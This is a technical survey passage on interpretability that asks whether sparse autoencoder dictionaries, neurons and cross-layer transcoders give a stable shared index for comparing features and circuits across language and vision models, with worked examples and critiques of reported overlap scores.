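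Different circuits can look the same if a shared dictionary merges features that are only roughly alike, and the same circuit can look different in each model if the dictionary stores a common feature twice.

### One dictionary for four language models

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) has come closest to a shared index for language models. It trains one dictionary on four models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 families. The models have different tokenizers, so the paper extends Jiralerspong and Bricken's alignment procedure to more than two models.

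As in a universal sparse autoencoder, each model has its own encoder and decoder. Ognev and colleagues use the combined strengths from all the models to select which entries will be active for each piece of text. They scale each model's strengths to the same total length so that a model with large numbers can't dominate, then add them up and keep the entries with the highest totals. In half of the training steps, they select entries using only one random model, so that researchers can later study one model without running the other three. The loss also rewards strengths from one model that can rebuild the states of the others.

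When each model chose its own entries, the shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for separate dictionaries. A universal sparse autoencoder trained on the same data reached 76.0%, and a crosscoder 57.4%. Replacing a model's real states with the shared dictionary's reconstructions harmed its predictions only slightly more than using a separate dictionary's reconstructions. The correlation between models in an entry's activation strengths was 1.8 times that for entries trained separately and matched afterwards.

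Ognev and colleagues can then attach a new model by training only an encoder and decoder for it, while the entries and their labels stay fixed. The new encoder is trained to select the same entries that are selected for the original models on the same text. The shared dictionary rebuilt the new models' internal states nearly as well as a dedicated dictionary did, even for models with a different architecture. Reusing the labels would save a lot of work. Jiralerspong and Bricken's labels took about 500,000 queries to a language model per experiment.

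Choosing the active entries separately for each model shows that the high correlations don't come only from choosing them jointly. But the encoders have still learned to predict one another's states, and an encoder can do this with information that its own model never uses. Suppose an entry represents Qwen's tendency to censor an answer. Llama's state on a question about Tiananmen Square contains enough information to predict when that entry will be active, even if Llama has no such tendency. The entry would then be active in both models on the same questions but part of a circuit in only one.

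The small loss in prediction quality shows that the dictionary's entries together preserve most of the information each model needs for prediction. Showing that a single entry plays the same role in each model would require intervening on that entry alone.

### Indexes based on words or images

Joint training creates common entries, but researchers can also use something that the models already have in common. Language models have words. At the end of a transformer, the unembedding matrix turns the final state into a score for every token, and researchers can apply it to a single feature direction:

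token scores = d × W_unembed

If a feature's direction d is (1, 0), and the columns for "goal" and "profit" are (2, 1) and (0, 3), the feature adds 2 to the score of "goal" and 0 to the score of "profit". These amounts don't depend on the model's choice of axes. Researchers can therefore compare two features from different models, even if the models' states have different lengths, by how much each feature adds to the scores of the tokens in both vocabularies.

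*Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) used such a projection to check that features for sentiment, topic and style made sense in four diffusion language models, which start from corrupted text and restore all positions in parallel over many steps. The features of MDLM and SEDD had an average cosine similarity of only 0.08, although the two models have the same architecture and training data and differ in their training loss. MDLM's features were more similar to those of two much larger models trained with the same kind of loss as MDLM, at 0.23 for DREAM and 0.15 for LLaDA.

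Zhou and colleagues conclude that the training objective matters more than the architecture. But only one of the four models, SEDD, has a different loss, so something else about SEDD could explain the low score. The averages are low even among models with the same kind of loss, with maximum values of 0.54 and 0.47.

Projection onto the vocabulary works best near the output, where a feature can affect the token scores directly. Earlier features often act through later layers. A feature that determines which name a later attention head ignores might favour no particular word when multiplied by the unembedding matrix, and two features with opposite effects on that head might produce similar token scores. Many intermediate results in a circuit are like this, so a vocabulary index would probably describe the end of a circuit better than its middle.

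Vision models have no common vocabulary, but researchers can show them the same images. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, did this with 162 models and 22,248 photographs of objects. For each model, they made a table S of how similar its states were for every pair of photographs, and approximated it as

S ≈ WWᵀ

where W has 50 columns and no negative numbers. Each column is a dimension that gives every photograph a weight. A dimension for animals, for instance, would give high weights to photographs of dogs and horses. The rows of W are the same photographs for every model, so researchers can compare the columns directly.

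They matched the 50 dimensions of each pair of models one to one, scored the matches by squared cosine, and corrected for the agreement expected by chance. A dimension's universality, meaning its average score across all the other models, ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated runs on the same model typically scored 0.84, so by comparison the most universal dimensions recurred quite consistently across models. When people looked at the photographs with the highest weights on each dimension, they found no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, but in only 4% of the most universal ones. Architecture, training data, objective and size did not explain which dimensions were universal.

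Mahner and colleagues found that universal dimensions were no more important to a model's similarity table than the dimensions specific to it (the correlation between universality and importance was 0.01). A dictionary that kept only the universal features could therefore leave out a large part of what each model represents. Thasarathan and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.63 between an entry's importance and how often it was active in all three models at once. Part of that correlation is automatic, because entries that are active more often tend to score higher on both measures. Joint training may account for some of the rest, since it pushes entries to match across models, whereas Mahner and colleagues decomposed each model separately.

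These dimensions are useful for cataloguing what vision models have in common, but they are too coarse for most circuits because only fifty of them cover 1,854 kinds of object. Each dimension is also a list of weights for photographs rather than a direction in the model's state, so researchers must find a corresponding direction before they can patch it.

### How much of each model the dictionaries cover

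Across these methods, many concepts in one model have recognisable counterparts in another, and some can be used to steer both models. But each joint dictionary covers only a small part of the models it was trained on.

| Dictionary | Models | Layers covered in each model |
|---|---|---|
| *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* | Three vision models | Final layer |
| Zhu and Luo | Three or four vision models | Final layer |
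| Jiralerspong and Bricken | Two language models at a time | One middle layer |
| Ognev and colleagues | Four language models, with others attached later | One layer |
| *fmxcoders* (2026) | One language model at a time | Eight middle layers |

The last row shows that one dictionary can cover several layers, but *fmxcoders* trains a separate dictionary for each model. None of these dictionaries covers every layer of two or more models.

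This is a serious limitation for circuits that span several layers, such as the John-and-Mary circuit. A single-layer dictionary could show that two models both represent the repeated name at that layer, but it would miss the rest of the circuit.

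## Is a dictionary stable enough to serve as an index?

Researchers can test whether rebuilding an index would give the same entries by training two sparse autoencoders on the same model and text, starting from different random weights, and checking whether the two dictionaries contain the same features.

### One model, two dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran this test on Pythia-160M. They trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 entries, on the output of the same MLP layer, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

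Paulo and Belrose paired the entries of the two dictionaries with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions, which detect features, and once on the decoder directions, which rebuild the state. They counted an entry as shared if it got the same partner both times and both cosines were at least 0.7. By this standard, the dictionaries shared 42% of their entries. Dictionaries of about 131,000 entries trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%.

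Some of the unmatched entries were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a short description predicted well when it would be active. The entry paired with it in the other dictionary responded to fragments of longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was 0.10.

Training more dictionaries raised the share of entries with a match, but only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the entries in a typical dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries overlapped less, which is a problem for an index that should cover as many features as possible. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary usefully divides up a model's states but is not a list of the features the model uses.

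Earlier studies reported overlaps above 90% for GPT-2, though with smaller dictionaries and a different type of autoencoder. Shared starting weights may explain some other encouraging results. Paulo and Belrose point out that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a public collection, started from the same seed, which probably helped another team match features between its layers. *Aligned Training* (2026) gives the same explanation for the apparent stability of "archetypal" autoencoders, which anchor their entries to the data.

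An index doesn't have to be unique, however. The Greenwich meridian is an arbitrary place to start measuring longitude, and it works because everyone uses it. Researchers could likewise freeze one dictionary and attach every new model to it, as Ognev and colleagues did with *SharedSAE*. This would fix what each label refers to, but the index would lack any features the dictionary missed. And if a dictionary trained from another seed would have divided the same states differently, a circuit described using the frozen entries might partly reflect the arbitrary choice of seed.

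### Which features come back

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the stability of each feature separately. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on layer 7 of GPT-2. For every feature in one dictionary, they calculated the share of the other 95 dictionaries that contained a match, meaning a feature whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original's. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the dictionaries and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

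About 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable, and the average feature reappeared in 75% of the other dictionaries. The 75% isn't directly comparable to the 42%, because Gerasimov and colleagues used a different model and smaller dictionaries, and they didn't require the encoder directions to match.

The unstable features also mattered less. Gerasimov and colleagues set some of the stable features to zero, then did the same with four times as many unstable ones, because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features did far more damage to both the rebuilt states and GPT-2's predictions. Many unstable features responded to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatically generated descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable features and 32% for stable ones.

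This is reassuring for circuits behind common behaviours but less so for those behind rare ones, because a feature that has little effect on average text can still be essential to a circuit that handles, say, legal citations.

Stability also depends on how the autoencoder keeps its strengths sparse. The standard ReLU version penalises the sum of the strengths. TopK keeps the k largest strengths for each state and sets the rest to zero, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of k. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for every entry. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between ReLU dictionaries than between TopK dictionaries, and Gerasimov and colleagues later confirmed this.

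| Autoencoder | Entries active at a time | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 11.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 72% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 3.8% |

The ReLU version needs almost three times as many active entries as TopK to rebuild the states about equally well. JumpReLU is a better compromise because it matches the best TopK version on explained variance with a third as many unstable features. TopK's share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens, so more training didn't eliminate the instability.

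Allowing many active entries can leave a dictionary with almost no stable features. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable with 64 active entries and 56% with 128, but almost none were with 256. The paper also shows how to predict which features are stable without training a second dictionary. A score combining six statistics from a single run ranks a stable feature above an unstable one 87% of the time. An index could use such a score to flag unreliable entries.

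Feature descriptions alone wouldn't reveal which features are unstable. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, yet their automatic descriptions could still score well.

### The same plane with different axes

A feature can fail to reappear even though the new dictionary covers the same part of the state. Consider a plane inside a model's state space, and write positions in it as two numbers. One dictionary has the entries (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Both can rebuild the state (1, 3) perfectly:

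1 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (1, 3)

3 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (1, 3)

The cosines between (1, 0) and the second dictionary's entries are 0.6 and −0.8, so (1, 0) has no match at a threshold of 0.7. The entry (0, 1) has a match with a cosine of 0.8, although that match also responds to the first number. Comparing entries one by one suggests that half the dictionary has changed, even though both dictionaries describe the same plane.

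Sparsity can determine the choice of axes, but only for some data. If the state is often (1, 0), the first dictionary needs one entry, while the second would need a negative strength, which most autoencoders don't allow. If the two numbers always occur together, as in (1, 3) or (1, 2), both dictionaries need two entries, so TopK doesn't favor either. A penalty on total strength can still distinguish them. For (1, 2), the strengths are 1 and 2 in the first dictionary and 2.2 and 0.4 in the second, so the second has the lower total, 2.6 rather than 3. This may be one reason why the ReLU version is more stable, though the axes it selects aren't necessarily the ones the model uses.

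Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data. They created 100 features in a 32-dimensional space and placed 20 of them in a single plane. Training recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but recovered those in the plane only about a quarter of the time.

Something similar seems to happen in GPT-2. The unstable features of one dictionary occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the main directions among the unstable features also described those in other dictionaries well. Shi and colleagues likewise expect the starting weights and the type of penalty to affect a dictionary's individual directions more than the subspaces it covers.

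Subspaces may therefore be safer index entries than single directions. The result of patching one coordinate depends on the choice of axes. For example, setting the first coordinate to zero turns (1, 3) into (0, 3) with the first dictionary, but into (−0.8, 0.6) with the second. Patching the whole plane replaces both coordinates, so the result is the same with either dictionary.

But subspaces are less specific. If a later layer reads only the first number, an entry for the whole plane doesn't show this. The subspace in GPT-2 is also far larger than a plane. Its effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a set of directions fills, was 59% to 65% of the maximum, or roughly 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. Even a random subspace of 450 dimensions would capture 59% of the squared length of a typical vector. Researchers would learn almost nothing about what a circuit does from an entry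 of that size, so they would have to divide it into small subspaces that are also reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues also don't claim that every unstable feature arises from a choice of axes.

### Training dictionaries that agree

Gerasimov and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by combining dictionaries. They pooled the features from several seeds, removed near-duplicates, started a new dictionary from the features that reappeared most often, and trained it briefly. The new dictionary rebuilt the states almost as well as a normal one and contained few unstable features. This method requires training several autoencoders to produce one dictionary.

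In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) wanted a single training run to give a reproducible result. They point out that agreeing on the dictionary isn't enough, because two encoders can use the same dictionary differently. For example, if a dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and two entries may be active at once, one encoder could write the state (1.6, 0.8) as 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8), and another as 1.6 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1). Two researchers using these encoders would then disagree about which features were present, even though their lists of features were identical.

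They prove that both the dictionary and the strengths are nearly unique if the rebuilding error is low, the data are varied enough, and entries that occur together are close to perpendicular. They then make three cumulative changes to TopK. The first allows negative strengths, so that a feature and its opposite can share an entry. The second penalises entries that occur together without being nearly perpendicular. The third lets the encoder revise its choice of entries over five steps.

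On artificial data with randomly chosen features, the three changes together raised the average cosine between matched entries from 0.61 to 0.999. On real models, the gains were modest, and the third change made the results worse. In the table, "overlap" is the number of matched entries active in both dictionaries divided by the number active in either.

| Version | Pythia-160M, cosine | Pythia-160M, overlap | Pythia-160M, rebuilding error | DINOv2, cosine | DINOv2, overlap |
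|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.166 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| With negative strengths | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.177 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| With penalty as well | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.179 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| With five-step encoder as well | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.148 | 0.81 | 0.36 |

Each autoencoder used 40 entries at a time, so an overlap of 0.40 means that two runs agreed on roughly 23 of them, and 0.63 means roughly 31. Most of the improvement on Pythia came from allowing negative strengths. The version with the lowest rebuilding error was the least stable, which Nelson and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training it.

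Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tried a simpler remedy, adding a small penalty on the squares of the autoencoder's weights. On Pythia-70M, the proportion of features shared between seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%, by the same strict criterion that Paulo and Belrose used. Steering with a feature had the expected effect in 13.0% of trials, up from 6.3%.

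These percentages cover only the entries that survived training, and the penalty eliminated about 90% of the dictionary's entries. In the version used for steering, 1,699 of 16,384 were left. The shared portion rose from under 2% of 16,384 entries (fewer than 330 features) to 35% of 1,699 (about 600), so the number of shared features rose much less than the percentage did. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller dictionary without the penalty would learn similar features, but they didn't test this.

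### Neurons as index entries

Researchers can avoid training a dictionary by using the model's own MLP neurons as entries. Neurons are part of the model, so they don't change between analyses. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a description as autoencoder features, and built a method for tracing circuits through them.

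Whether the same neurons exist in other models is a separate matter. Gurnee and colleagues tested this in 2024 with five copies of GPT-2 trained from different seeds. Using 100 million tokens, they found each neuron's most correlated counterpart in every other copy. They then subtracted a baseline, the highest correlation with any axis of a randomly rotated layer:

excess correlation = average of (highest correlation with a neuron − highest correlation with a rotated axis)

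A neuron with an average best correlation of 0.8 and a baseline of 0.2 has an excess of 0.6. They called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, a threshold they admit is arbitrary. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (about 1.3%) passed. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and about 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Contravariance theory would predict far more matches if these models were close to minimal.

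Most of the neurons that did recur were easy to interpret. Some respond to a single word, and 18 of the 26 letters have a neuron that responds to the letter and to words that start with it. Others track position in the text or respond to topics such as places in Canada. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed such neurons through training and found that over 80% were still universal at later stages. Removing them significantly worsened the models' predictions.

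It is unclear whether neurons recur less often in larger models. Shi and colleagues point out that the baseline could explain the lower share of universal neurons in GPT-2 medium. If a neuron's best correlation stays at 0.8 but the baseline rises from 0.2 to 0.35, the excess falls from 0.6 to 0.45 and the neuron no longer counts as universal, even though its match is just as good.

### Clear meanings and matching neurons

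In late 2026, several researchers argued that neurons are much easier to understand than most of the field had assumed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity, so one neuron can have two. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the exact number depends on what counts as one job.

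*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion by November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), reports that setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero in the newer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B increased the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of the computation on any one token therefore runs through relatively few neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same increase in 23 models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many per token as the smallest, so its circuits could involve many more dictionary entries.

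Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking program John the Ripper, and in both cases it adds "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when they move it to most other layers of the same model. One set of labels might therefore cover many layers, which the single-layer dictionaries can't do.

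None of this shows that another model has the same neurons. Suppose one model has separate neurons for pets and farm animals, while a second has separate neurons for mammals and birds. Each neuron has a single clear meaning, but none has an exact counterpart in the other model. Cammarata's own account suggests how such differences could arise. Cammarata trained image classifiers of many sizes, and a small one might have a single neuron for cars where a larger one had several for different kinds of car. Neurons also acquire related meanings during training. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", and a neuron that started the same way in another training run might develop differently.

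The low figures from GPT-2 don't rule out a neuron index for current models, because Gurnee and colleagues matched neurons only by when they were active. Two neurons that both add "John" could be active on different texts and so go unmatched. A better test would be to train modern models from several seeds and compare what their neurons contribute as well as what activates them.

Neurons correspond when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, since fine-tuning starts from the original weights and keeps the numbering. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared such models neuron by neuron and found that fine-tuning reuses the neurons' existing functions. This helped them find hidden behaviours that fine-tuning had introduced. A neuron index is therefore already practical for a base model and its fine-tuned versions, though it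 can't yet extend to models trained separately.

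## Do matched features lead to matched connections?

A dictionary lists a model's features but not how they affect each other. Two vision models could both have features for long ears, fur and "rabbit", yet one could recognise rabbits mainly by their ears and the other mainly by their fur.

### Cross-layer transcoders

Sparse autoencoders make it hard to trace connections between features, because one feature's effect on a later one passes through the nonlinear neurons of an MLP layer and so depends on everything else in the state. A transcoder avoids this problem by approximating the MLP layer. It takes the state that enters the layer, computes the strengths of a few features, and uses them to predict what the layer adds to the residual stream. Each feature contributes its strength times a fixed direction to the output.

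Similar features often appear in several layers in a row, which fills a circuit with near-copies. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer but can write to that layer and all later ones. If xₖ is the state entering the MLP at layer k, the feature strengths aₖ and the predicted output ŷₙ of layer n are

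aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖ xₖ)

ŷₙ = Σ D(k→n) aₖ, summed over all layers k ≤ n

Eₖ contains the directions that layer k's features read, and D(k→n) contains the directions they write to layer n. Suppose a feature at layer 4 has a strength of 3 and writes (1, 0) to layer 4 and (0.5, 1) to layer 5. It adds (3, 0) to layer 4's predicted output and (1.5, 3) to layer 5's. Training minimises the total prediction error plus a penalty that keeps most strengths at zero.

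Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features on a small 18-layer language model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. When they replaced all the small model's MLP layers with the largest transcoder, the modified model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts, in a set that excluded the easiest ones. Academic groups can now train smaller transcoders. Draye, Palit and colleagues trained one for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight GPUs (*CLT-Forge*, 2026).

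### Reading a circuit from an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how features affected one another on a single prompt. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns and normalisation at their values from the original run. They also add the transcoder's errors back in as separate nodes, so that the output matches the model's exactly. The effect of one feature on another's input is then linear:

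edge from s to t = strength of s × (directions that s writes before t's layer · direction that t reads)

Suppose s is the layer-4 feature above, and t is a layer-6 feature that reads the direction (2, −1) at the same token. The directions that s writes to layers 4 and 5 add up to (1.5, 1). The inner product of this sum with (2, −1) is 2, so the edge from s to t is 3 × 2 = 6. If s and t are at different tokens, the calculation also includes the frozen attention heads that carry the information across.

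A full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers remove nodes with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. They then label the remaining features and group those with similar roles.

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has several parallel paths. One combines the final digits, 6 and 9, into features for a sum ending in 5, while others estimate the sum's approximate size. Together they give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 but kept the original size estimate. When they suppressed the features for the 9, it answered 91. The same reasoning predicts 92, so the explanation is incomplete.

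They found the same overall structure in the 18-layer model, and one part of it may be hard to avoid. Suppose a feature's input is u(a) + v(b) for the sum a + b, and the feature is active when this is positive. If it is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, then

[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)] > 0

At least one bracket on the right must be positive, so the feature is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step from the two separate numbers. Both models have intermediate features that respond to particular combinations, such as a 6 and a 9. This constraint is a good reason to expect similar steps in different models, but it also applies to the transcoder, which might need such features even if the model did part of the computation elsewhere.

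Other groups have since built attribution graphs for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, reports that the groups reproduced many of the original findings. These comparisons rely on people recognising similar features and paths, so they don't provide a score for how closely two circuits match.

The graphs also leave out what determines where the model attends. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". Its graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word, and finding the right word to attend to is the main job of an induction circuit. The John-and-Mary circuit consists of attention heads, so comparing attribution graphs would miss much of it too.

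Each edge also applies to only one prompt. The weight between two features, such as the factor of 2 in the example, is the same on every prompt, so researchers could compare weights across models instead. However, with millions of features sharing the residual stream, many pairs have large weights but are never active together. Two models could differ on all of those weights without behaving differently. Ameisen and colleagues reduce this interference by multiplying each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together, but the result can then depend more on the features' activity than on their connection.

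### Universal circuits in vision models

*Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* is the most direct test of whether circuits match when features do. Thasarathan and colleagues extended cross-layer transcoders to two models at once. They trained these "universal circuits" on pairs of large vision models, with losses that encourage sparse features and accurate outputs. For a class such as "rabbit", they pruned each model's circuit and kept only the shared features that remained in both.

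Typically a few hundred features remained for each pair of models, enough to give 89–98% of the full circuit's classification accuracy in both. This is substantial because the features span several layers, unlike those in earlier joint dictionaries. The percentages are relative to the full circuit, though. If a full circuit kept 90% of a model's accuracy, shared features that kept 89% of the circuit's accuracy would keep about 80% of the model's.

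Hundreds of other shared features remained in only one model's circuit. Thasarathan and colleagues attribute this to the models weighting the same concepts differently. Two models can therefore share a feature that belongs to the circuit for a class in only one of them, as in the example of the rabbit's ears and fur.

The accuracy figures also show which features are sufficient, but not how they are connected. Similarly, the transfer method of Shao and colleagues scores components but not connections. The same features could be sufficient in two models even if one detects ears and fur separately and the other uses its ear feature to activate its fur feature.

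Makou and colleagues found that this distinction can matter a great deal within one model, Pythia-1.4B. They took the connections common to circuits from five kinds of prompt and tested how well the model could continue a repeated sequence using only those connections. Accuracy was about 12%. It rose by 85 percentage points when they also kept every other outgoing connection from the same components, which suggests that the circuits had nearly all the components they needed but were missing important connections.

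Models with the same architecture can have quite different patterns of connections. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) compares three such vision transformers, each trained differently. CLIP, trained to match images with captions, has dense connections between concepts in its deep layers. DINO, trained on images without labels, has its strongest connections in the shallow and middle layers. The third model, trained on labelled images, relies mostly on connections between neighbouring layers. The comparison covers only where the connections are, so it doesn't establish whether matched concepts have the same connections.

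Thasarathan and colleagues also transferred a class from one model to another without gradient training in the second model. This is stronger evidence than a count of shared features, because the transferred parts had to work with the second model's features. But it shows that the second model can use the first model's method, which may differ from the method it would have learned on its own.

### What joint training could build in

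Joint training may have produced some of this agreement. Besides favouring shared features, it may teach each model's encoder to predict other models' states, as the same group's *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* trains encoders to do. A shared feature may therefore be one that only one model uses in its computation.

Training for accurate outputs could also lead the transcoder to learn one simple route from image to answer and use it for both models, even if they reach the answer differently. Two good classifiers give the same answer for most images, so any features that predict the correct class will help reproduce both models' outputs.

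Researchers could test whether a joint transcoder creates false agreement between circuits by training one on two networks built to solve the same task by different steps. If it still finds a large common circuit, the agreement comes from the method. They could also train a separate transcoder on each network and match the features afterwards, which avoids pushing the features to agree during training but introduces matching errors.

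Comparing class circuits across models requires a further control. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) finds that, in a vision transformer, the connections needed to distinguish two classes mostly appear in both classes' own circuits. If two models' rabbit circuits shared a few hundred features, many of those could therefore detect edges, textures and objects in general. Comparing one model's rabbit circuit with the other's truck circuit would show how much of the overlap is specific to rabbits.

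### Overlap scores and matching errors

To compare connections directly, researchers usually divide the number of edges that two circuits share by the number that appear in either:

overlap = shared edges / all edges in either circuit

This is the Jaccard index. If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 50, they have 150 different edges in total and an overlap of 0.33. If each circuit contains a random fraction p of the same model's edges, the expected overlap is about

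p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

Two random circuits that each keep 10% of the edges will overlap by about 0.05, and two that each keep half will overlap by 0.33. A score of 0.33 can therefore be strong evidence that two circuits match if each keeps 10% of the edges, but it is no evidence if each keeps half.

An edge in one model can match an edge in another only if the features at both ends match. Suppose researchers match each feature correctly with a probability of 0.7, and the errors are independent. The chance that they correctly match both ends of an edge is 0.7² = 0.49, and the chance that they correctly match every feature on a four-feature path is 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24.

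Even two identical circuits would then get a low score. If each has 100 edges and only 49 are matched correctly, the overlap is 49/(200 − 49) = 0.32, assuming the wrong matches produce no shared edges. So a low overlap between two models may reflect poor matching of their features rather than different circuits.

Two dictionaries trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their features in Paulo and Belrose's test. At that rate, researchers could match about 18% of edges and 3% of four-feature paths. These figures are probably too low for important circuits, because the features with the largest effects tend to be more stable. Errors may also cluster, for example if researchers match features about animals well and features about legal citations badly. If the errors on a path always occurred together, the chance of matching the whole path would be as high as 0.7.

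One-to-one matching creates its own errors when models divide a concept differently. In one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues found three features for the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. They also tested 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. If another model had one general "during" feature, it could be matched to at most one of the specialised features. Grouping related features would solve this, but the researchers had to group them by hand because no automated method worked well enough.

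### Reported overlaps between model families

Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026), in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, report much higher overlaps than this arithmetic implies. They trained a separate dictionary on each model, found circuits for several tasks and matched the circuits' features by how strongly their activations correlated. Their "cross-layer transcoder" is closer to an autoencoder for each layer, plus a network that predicts the next layer's features.

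| Models | Modular arithmetic | Factual questions | WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and Pythia | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| GPT-2 and Llama | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Pythia and Llama | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Llama-7B and Llama-70B | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

At least two of these scores are inconsistent with the sizes of the circuits, which weakens what would otherwise be impressive evidence that different model families have similar circuits, particularly for arithmetic. Uddin and colleagues report 3,412 edges in Llama-7B's circuit for modular arithmetic and 8,923 in Llama-70B's. Even if every edge in the smaller circuit had its own match in the larger one, the overlap would be only 3,412/8,923 = 0.38, less than half the reported 0.82. For factual questions, the circuits have 4,891 and 9,234 edges, so the overlap can't exceed 0.53, but the table gives 0.74.

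One possible explanation is that the matching let several edges in one model count as matches for a single edge in the other. The overlap formula would then lose its usual meaning, and the scores between families would have the same problem.

The scores would also require accurate feature matching. Even two identical circuits would reach an overlap of 0.73 only if researchers matched about 84% of the edges correctly. If errors are independent, they would have to match 92% of the features to do that.

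Uddin and colleagues give no chance baseline or error bars for these overlaps. A useful baseline would keep the matched features but shuffle the connections between them, since the question is whether the connections match once the features do. Llama-7B's arithmetic circuit has 198 features, and its edges connect about 17% of the 19,503 possible pairs. Two random sets of connections of that size would overlap by about 0.10. The true baseline would be higher because features in the same layer can't be connected, which leaves fewer possible pairs.

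### Different connections with the same effect

The overlap between circuits found in repeated searches of a single model sets a practical limit on the overlap to expect between models. In Pythia-1.4B, the circuits Makou and colleagues found overlapped by only 0.39 on average for equally common words and 0.37 for words of different frequencies. A score of 0.35 between two models might therefore be about the best this method could produce, even with perfect feature matching.

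These overlaps are still far above chance. The circuits in Pythia-1.4B keep about 2.8% of the model's edges, and two random circuits of that size would overlap by 0.014. In Pythia-70M, circuits for different word frequencies overlapped by 0.76, but they keep 31% of the edges, so random circuits would overlap by 0.18. Relative to chance, the larger model's circuits overlap much more.

Combining the results of several searches would give a better starting point for comparing models than using the result of any one search. Makou and colleagues kept only the connections that appeared for at least three of the five kinds of prompt. In the four larger models, this closed at least 99% of the gap in accuracy between the connections common to all five kinds and the full circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, such combined circuits from repeated searches had an overlap of 0.66.

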